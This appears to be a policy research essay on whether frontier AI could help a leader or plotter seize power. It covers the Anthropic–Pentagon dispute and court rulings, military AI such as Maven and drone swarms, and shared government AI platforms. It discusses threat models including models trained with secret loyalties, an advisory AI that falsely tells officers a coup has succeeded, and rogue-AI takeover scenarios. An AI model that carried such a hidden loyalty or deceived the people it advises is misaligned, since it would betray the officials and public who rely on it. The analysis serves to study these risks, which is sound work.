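A national leader could get frontier AI from a company more easily where the state has more power over developers. In China, where the ruling party controls developers more directly, a leader might get it quickly. American officials have relied on contracts, voluntary agreements and laws that Congress wrote with other threats in mind. They used all three in 2026, in disputes that give some idea of who would prevail if a leader and a developer disagreed.

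### What American officials get, and on what terms

The first formal agreements covered testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer. No law required either company to sign. Testers can also get more access than customers do, as in the July 2026 hacking tests, which were run with safeguards switched off.

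In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir's software on Amazon's servers. A month later OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril said they would use OpenAI's models to improve defences against drones. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

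Anthropic's terms are the best documented, because they became evidence in a lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

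Anthropic could not enforce those two prohibitions by technical means. It cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. A monitor inside Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also cannot alter a model or shut it down once the military has it. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

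The government could therefore stop using Claude at any time, while Anthropic could withhold the next version but not switch off the current one. This matters a good deal for coup risk, because a general who had decided to overthrow the government could keep running the model for as long as he controlled the computers. A usage policy restrains officials who expect to answer to a court if they break it, but he would have little reason to care about a breach of contract.

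A model's training can stop an official where a contract cannot, because the model can refuse a request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its purposes. The episode was harmless, but it shows that a supplier may loosen a model's training when an important customer complains.

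### The quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing putting Anthropic's model Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

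Autonomous weapons could help a coup succeed by replacing unwilling soldiers, and mass surveillance could do so by identifying opponents before they organise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in a January essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but in the negotiations he argued more narrowly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI would make possible. The first objection will weaken as models improve, so a supplier that relied on it alone might eventually have to drop its objection.

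Pentagon officials thought Anthropic was claiming a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this complaint to media reports on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael never identified any attempt to stop it. Still, commanders have good reason to want assurance before a raid that their software will work.

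On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a security danger. Or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

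Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws.

Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Their speed suggests that a government can switch AI suppliers more easily than its dependence on AI might imply, at least while that dependence is limited. It also means that a president could use the same power to drop AI systems that refuse improper orders and replace them with more obedient ones.

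But the two sides stayed in contact. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic offered government agencies Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, for defensive work. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. By then Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the measures against the company.

### Why two courts disagreed

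Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. Officials had first warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. They later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version of Claude. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

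Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his own memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she accepted that it could choose any supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied a 2018 law that covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and held that the law required no bad motive. Anthropic deliberately trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company had no remote switch, but the court reasoned that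 the military would need new versions and could not rely on AI "trapped in amber".

Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different wording of the two laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The judges did disagree about motive. Katsas, whom Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes, relied on timing, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. But Amodei rejected the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement, so the timing alone cannot show which provoked the response. The memorandum's complaints about the press are better evidence, and they support Lin's account.

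The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop covert sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling could be used to coerce suppliers (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

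Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, disagrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier that military operations depend on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin's court that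 contractors could still use Claude for other work.

### Early access and the June withdrawal

The government also sought influence over models it was not buying. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licences, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice.

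On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July.

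The government had serious reason to worry, because Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. This kind of ability reportedly prompted the directive. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The limit was nominally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose 19 days of sales of its best models.

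The White House took a softer approach on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls and an independent external auditor, who would report to a committee of each company's board. They also promised to appoint a team to stop their AI from breaking into other people's systems. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

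Its critics consider this far too weak. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. The promises could still reduce one kind of coup risk if auditors looked for hidden loyalties in models and reported them to directors willing to confront the chief executive. They offer much less protection against a president, because they cover only the companies' conduct and don't limit what officials may do with the models. If Trump picks the overseers himself, they will be badly placed to check him.

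### Do the partnerships favour a few officials?

There is a good case that American officials have privileged access to AI. They can examine some models before public release, and the military has used versions that the supplier cannot monitor. In June, officials also showed that they could cut off other users. For 19 days, an American newspaper, opposition party or state government could not use either of Anthropic's two best models. Anthropic still had the weights, and the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The government order created a brief, mild form of exclusive access, with no need for secrecy.

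It was mild because other companies' models remained available. A month of early access is also short compared with the four months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A plotter would have to do something decisive within that month or prevent the model's release.

Access has also been wider than "a few officials" suggests. Anthropic's August 2025 agreement with the government's purchasing agency offered Claude Gov to Congress, the courts and civilian departments. If lawmakers and judges have the same models as the president's staff, they are harder to outmanoeuvre. But a shared government platform might not protect the country in a crisis, since whoever runs it might be able to cut off Congress and the courts.

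The administration also did not behave as though it wanted to monopolise the best AI. It spent much of the year trying to remove one of the strongest developers from government. This is evidence against a deliberate plan, but weaker evidence about how easily a future leader could make one. The least visible arrangements matter most; for example, officials who receive a model for testing could also use it for other work, and outsiders would struggle to find out. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

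### Do suppliers hold the government back?

Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and the president, and survived. It won an injunction within a month, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it even after the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their stance matters because a leader who wants a company to build something improper still needs its staff to build it, at least until AI can do their jobs.

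The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after the refusal. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within days, if not hours, of the break with Anthropic. The terms apparently included some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. If he was right, competition between suppliers helped the government avoid a restriction.

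A leader needs only one willing supplier. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the four companies with Pentagon agreements had a 90% chance of refusing an improper demand, regardless of what the others did, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, it would be about 6%. In reality, the companies watch one another. The treatment of Anthropic may have made its rivals more compliant, although a company that saw its competitors refuse might find it easier to do the same.

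But competition makes exclusive access harder to get, because a president's opponents can turn to rival developers. Having several suppliers therefore does more to stop one group from gaining a large AI advantage over everyone else than to stop a government from using AI in ways that one supplier would forbid.

The government's argument deserves more weight than the rhetoric of the dispute might suggest. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. Its intentions may be good, but a dishonest executive at any developer could use the same power to give military AI a secret loyalty. The Pentagon is right to want protection against that, but switching to a more agreeable company does not provide it, because the new supplier also trains its own models. Independent testing would help more, and the supplier could keep its limits on what officials may do with its models.

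An "all lawful uses" clause would give only limited protection against a coup. It would not permit one on paper, because overthrowing the Constitution is unlawful, but during a crisis the executive's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against President Yoon only months after other people had stopped him by refusing to cooperate. An AI system trained to accept its user's account of the law would not have provided the protection that those refusals did.

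All of this assumes that the company and the government want different things. If a president and a chief executive decided to seize power together, the company would waive its terms and the president would not need to threaten it. Rival developers could still give other people good models, unless the president used export controls or the testing framework to stop them. The September commitment would be unlikely to expose such an alliance, because the auditors' reports would go to the company's directors, not to Congress.

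## How far have armed forces come to rely on AI instead of people?

A president who got a frontier model from a willing company would still need soldiers to surround parliament and keep other troops away. AI would remove that need only if it could replace the soldiers, and most military AI does less than that.

Armies use AI at three levels. It can advise by summarising intelligence, drafting plans or predicting what an enemy will do. It can select targets, while one person approves each strike and others carry it out. Or it can act as an autonomous force that uses weapons without soldiers.

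Soldiers can still refuse orders when AI only plans operations or selects targets. An officer can ignore a computer's plan, and if he adopts it, his troops can still disobey him. When AI selects targets, the person reviewing a strike can reject it and the pilot can turn back. When autonomous machines carry out the order, only the few people who command, maintain or train them can refuse.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much easier to meet. FAS, an American science-policy group, quotes it as a weapon that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without a human operator stepping in again. Because the definition covers only what happens after activation, a drone that hunts by itself counts even if it needs three people to arm, fuel and launch it. Each of those people can refuse, so an army could own thousands of autonomous weapons without having an autonomous force.

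### Maven in the Iran war

The best-documented case of AI selecting targets is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven picks out possible targets using data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. It helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a conference that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson 2026).

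A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Approving each strike could have taken longer, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared part of the list beforehand. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the system gives them.

One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

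Minab matters for coup risk because operators can refuse an unlawful order only if they can tell that it is unlawful. Someone approving a long list of coordinates in a hurry may not know who is at each of them. By contrast, the South Korean soldiers whom President Yoon sent to drag lawmakers out of parliament knew what he was asking of them. When AI selects the targets, people can still refuse, but it is harder for them to know when they should, at least for strikes from a distance.

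The war also suggests that hitting targets quickly does not bring control of a country. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which is still attacking American forces in the region. A plotter at home would have advantages that a foreign attacker lacks, such as a claim to lawful authority, but he would also need officials to obey him after the shooting, which Maven can't make them do.

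The system has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, or roughly one for every twenty American troops. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's spending limit to more than $1 billion, though actual spending may be lower.

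Compute limits how much further this can go. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the same conference that compute was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on secret data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon wants Congress to fund government-owned data centres run by contractors. If a general misused a model there, no cloud company would be in a position to notice, but the contractor's staff might notice and object.

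### How advice could change what officers believe

AI that only advises leaves every soldier free to disobey, but its advice can affect whether he wants to. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up possible courses of action, a job normally done by an officer's planning staff. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that such systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine instead of using one's own judgement. They also worry that commanders who all rely on similar models will lose the variety of views that would help them spot what the models miss.

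Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters exploit this. Most of the armed forces use the same advisory system because it is better than the alternatives. A few senior officers gain control of it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. They need no autonomous weapons to do this. If Singh is right that officers mainly want to avoid the losing side, the coup could succeed because enough of them believed the false report.

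The scenario is plausible but would be hard to carry out. Officers also have telephones, televisions and colleagues, and once units called one another, they would begin to doubt a claim that the whole army had joined. But the lie would only need to last for the first few hours, when many coups are decided. Maven gives over 100,000 people access to a shared picture of the battlefield, but there is no public evidence that officers consult it, or any other AI system, about whom to obey. An honest AI adviser could also help the defenders by telling officers that an order was illegal.

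### American plans and rules for autonomous weapons

The United States is reorganising its forces around drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

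A new command of this kind requires an act of Congress, and the memo tells officials to discuss its powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress passes no legislation, the memo adds, the secretary can delegate whatever powers he already has. A determined secretary could therefore put part of the plan into effect without Congress.

The command does not amount to an autonomous force. Its mission is largely to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, and the memo orders the services to create career paths in robotics, which suggests the Pentagon does not expect to do without people soon. The command would, however, change who controls the weapons. Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a single headquarters for drones could make that rule harder to keep. But each service will set up its own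 component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, so some control may stay divided.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. When the department issued this version, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it set requirements for such weapons but did not prohibit the development of any particular one (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some American weapons could already operate fully autonomously, and only policy keeps a human involved, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

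These rules offer weak protection against a coup. The original directive aimed to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks, such as software errors or enemy hacking, but a coup plotter would intend the attack. The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so its leaders can rewrite it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology compliance site, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within about 90 days, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

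Forethought points out that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, while its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If an army replaced those operators with the same kind of AI, nothing between the commander and the weapon would check whether an order was legal.

### What is known about Chinese systems

Much of the public evidence on China comes from what its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for systems to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

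Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. Their data leave out classified purchases, so the PLA may be further along than the requests suggest. But a request shows only what an army wants, and many of these may never have produced anything that troops use.

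More recent records support the same conclusion. Two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA had sought servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has also looked at running several Chinese models on isolated internal networks. DeepSeek and Qwen both have open-weight versions, which their developers could not withhold from the PLA.

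There is less evidence about targeting. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said China had been adding AI to the networks that find and strike targets "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). His access to classified intelligence gives his warning some weight, but he offered no figures.

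China's drone swarms are easier to observe because state media publicize them. On 25 March 2026, state television broadcast the first full demonstration of a system called Atlas, which uses one vehicle to launch the drones, another to command them and a third for support. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes an institute of the state electronics group CETC as saying that China is speeding up its move from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. Although boastful, the claim also implies that the move is far from finished. The institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat.

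Training shows a similar pattern. In an exercise shown on state television in January, a Chinese navy unit used several attack drones to play the enemy, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) reports that fighter pilots are learning to fly alongside unmanned aircraft, but that the unmanned aircraft in this training are still simulated. China is studying Ukraine's drone war more systematically than any other outside power, but only as an observer, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026).

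Chinese military writers want to go much further. One argues that air combat will inevitably come to rely on AI-controlled unmanned aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2026). CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* highlights PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that would fight in cities with minimal human oversight. The research is aimed at a possible war over Taiwan, but it is especially relevant to coups because plotters usually have to take and hold a capital city.

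China's reason for wanting AI may matter as much as its progress. American officials praise Maven for helping commanders decide faster. If China's leaders want AI because they doubt their officers, they have more reason to let it overrule them, and the Communist Party's control of the army might make that easier to impose.

### Would a few automated battalions be enough?

Forethought thinks a partly automated army could be enough for a coup without soldiers, because some past coups needed only a few battalions. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so three large ones would be about 0.15% of the more than two million people in the American armed forces.

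But those coups succeeded only because officers in the rest of the army chose to stay out. Three automated battalions would give a plotter a force certain to make the first move. The army's human majority would still decide the outcome unless those battalions could defeat everyone else.

Machines might even make that majority more willing to fight. Niger's army command dreaded killing fellow soldiers in 2023. Officers facing robots would have less reason for that dread, although they could still fear losing. A small automated force would therefore be most dangerous if something also kept human units passive, such as a lawful-looking order from the president or false advice from a system that officers trusted.

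Singular loyalty, secret loyalty or hacking could turn military AI against the government only if the state had already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Forethought adds another route, secretly building new weapons. This wouldn't depend on earlier deployment, but it would require AI that could run weapons research and factories with hardly any human help.

### Steckler's case that seizing hard power is difficult

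Jake Steckler, who once commanded a military company with attack helicopters and drones, thinks scenarios of this kind underestimate how hard it is to take over an army. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about rogue AI seizing power for itself, so only some of his points apply to human plotters.

He begins with the fact that AI would have to want power. That obstacle disappears if a person supplies the motive.

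American military equipment is spread over some 750 foreign bases as well as those at home, and it is generally locked up and disconnected from the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, says AI agents could have disabled almost none of that equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company executive or a hacker could carry out a coup. It applies much less to a president or a general, who can order someone to unlock the armoury.

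But that person has to obey, and here Steckler's argument applies to every plotter. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots. People also have to switch on the small ones before flight and load the larger ones onto catapults. A launch crew can refuse an order just as infantry can. The crew is smaller than the infantry it might replace, though, so a plotter would have fewer people to win over even while drones still needed crews.

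Steckler also stresses how slowly armies change. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon ran part of its nuclear command system on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. This slowness makes a fully automated army unlikely any time soon, no matter who wants one. A few automated battalions are more plausible, because a head of state could automate one favoured unit much sooner than the rest. But he would have to do it while Congress, the press and other officers were watching, and Steckler expects people to become more alert to AI's dangers over time.

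Overall, Steckler argues that a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen together. As an invented example, if it took five steps and each had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. A president who already had the motive and lawful access to the weapons would need only three of those steps, so his chance would be 12.5%. The steps are also linked, since a government that skipped one safeguard in the rush of war would probably skip others. Steckler gives good reason to doubt a robot coup in the next few years, but his argument is weakest for leaders who already command the army.

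### Which country is further along?

The United States is ahead in using AI to select targets. Its Maven system has been used in a major war and has over 100,000 users, while China has shown nothing comparable in combat. Both countries are developing AI that advises commanders, and China may want it more. It is hard to say who leads in drone swarms, because the evidence is mostly Chinese demonstrations and American plans.

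Neither country is close to having an autonomous force. No public evidence shows either one fielding even a battalion that could arm, launch, supply and repair itself without soldiers. The Autonomous Warfare Command's October 2027 target is only for a headquarters to start work. An autonomous force is probably years away, though faster progress in robotics could shorten that time.

The two countries' lead over other countries is also smaller in military AI than in frontier models. Probasco and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta alongside Maven as AI systems that support military decisions, and neither Israel nor Ukraine builds frontier AI. Steckler writes that the drones in service today use narrow AI, built for particular tasks, instead of frontier models. As long as that remains true, a country at war may automate its army sooner than a country with better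 AI laboratories. The frontier countries would gain a clear military head start only if general-purpose models became good enough to operate weapons.

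## Does uneven adoption across government protect against a takeover?

Someone who seized power with a fully automated army would still need police, tax offices and ministries to carry out his decisions. Forethought describes how a leader might secure the obedience of these institutions without using the military. In its scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but he replaces staff with loyal AI systems anyway, and the courts allow it.

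The obvious objection is that government departments, armed services, states and provinces buy different AI systems at different speeds. A president who controlled the AI in one ministry might find that another used a different company's product and that a third still relied on clerks, who could refuse his orders.

### How uneven American adoption is

Most federal agencies have to list their AI uses every year. The latest combined list, for 2025, has 3,611 uses, about twice the 2024 total, at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Five agencies account for 52% of the uses: the health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice. The Small Business Administration reported seven uses, and its officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that these were "not close to full implementation",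 according to MeriTalk.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports an average of 211 AI uses at large agencies, 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. Of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were in the pilot stage or earlier.

These counts are a crude measure of how much agencies depend on AI, because one entry might be a chatbot for a whole department and another a tool for a single laboratory. Reporting habits also change. NASA's total rose from about 18 to 425 in a year. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the government-wide increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA. Brookings found growth of 69%, not 105%, because it started from a higher total for 2024.

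States and cities add thousands more buyers. They run most of the country's police forces and its elections, so a president could not take over policing or elections just by controlling federal software. But they often buy from the same companies as federal agencies. Pennsylvania began a trial of ChatGPT for state employees in January 2024, and federal agencies can buy ChatGPT through a government-wide deal that lasts until 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

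The federal government has also tried to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The dispute is mainly about what states may require of AI companies. If the federal government won, developers might escape some state rules on disclosing safety problems, but governors would still choose the software their state police use.

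### Many products, few models

Offices that buy different products may still depend on the same AI. Suppose 100 government offices use 40 products, each serving two or three offices, and every product runs on one of three models. Model A is used in 55 offices, model B in 30 and model C in 15. In this invented example, the offices have 40 independent systems if we count products, but only three if we count models.

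| Layer | How many | Offices that one of them reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 100 | 1 |
| Products | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Models | 3 | 15, 30 or 55 |
| Shared platform, if every office used the same one | 1 | 100 |

A plotter trying to reach 55 offices would need help inside all 55 if he went office by office, but he could also reach them through about 22 products or through Model A alone. The three models also offer less variety than three equally popular ones would. A standard way to adjust for unequal shares is to square each share, add the squares and divide one by the total. The result here is 1 ÷ (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²), or the equivalent of about 2.4 equally popular models.

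Which layer to count depends on the danger. If someone at the developer trained a secret loyalty into model A, the loyalty could reach all 55 offices at once, provided it survived any further training by the product makers. A president who wanted open obedience usually couldn't retrain the model, so he would have to change the instructions and permissions that each office gives its AI, and two copies of one model can follow different instructions. Protection against him therefore depends on how many people control those settings, and a shared platform could reduce that number to a handful.

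The federal list doesn't show how many different models are behind its 3,611 AI uses, and most entries give no details about how the system was developed. Microsoft's products dominate the list, but only 102 uses, or under 3%, involve its Copilot assistant, and 25 involve Anthropic's Claude. Many of the other uses are narrower, such as finding patterns in data.

### The spread of shared platforms

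In April 2025 the US military services were using different AI tools, but most of this variation had gone within ten months. That April the Army blocked an Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. The Army had its own tool, CamoGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a single portal to commercial AI models for its roughly 3 million personnel. By early February 2026 every service except the Coast Guard had made it the preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory, and the Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT. The Army also kept its older tools, and the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, kept building its own.

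By September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The figure is uncertain, because Graham (2026) reports a higher number from the same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Many of these people had used AI before, since NIPRGPT had 700,000 users before it closed.

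GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, opened with only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The approved versions handle unclassified work such as logistics, planning documents and travel forms, and control over such routine work would do little to help anyone take over an army. But the Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. By April, its staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The portal will matter far more for coup risk if commanders come to rely on those agents.

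Civilian agencies are moving in the same direction, but more slowly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, runs a shared AI platform called USAi. MeriTalk reported that more than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026 and that the GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. The GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told MeriTalk that many agencies have only one or two large cloud providers, which limits the models they can use. USAi gives agencies a wider choice of models, but it also means that many of them get their AI through one organisation.

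Purchasing is also becoming more centralized. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies have wide discretion in how they buy AI, but presidential orders in 2025 required them to consolidate their buying in the GSA. In October 2026 the GSA offered every agency 40% off Claude, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Eight months earlier, several agencies had dropped Claude within days on Trump's orders. An order to drop a product is much easier to obey than an order to use one unlawfully, but the variety of software across government still did little to slow this one.

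Separate systems do not necessarily keep out a central team with the president's backing. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team set up in early 2025, got into systems at many agencies. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed six of them, it could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. Two agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. A president who wanted control over agencies' work might begin with a similar team, although access to data does not by itself give that control.

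### China's local copies

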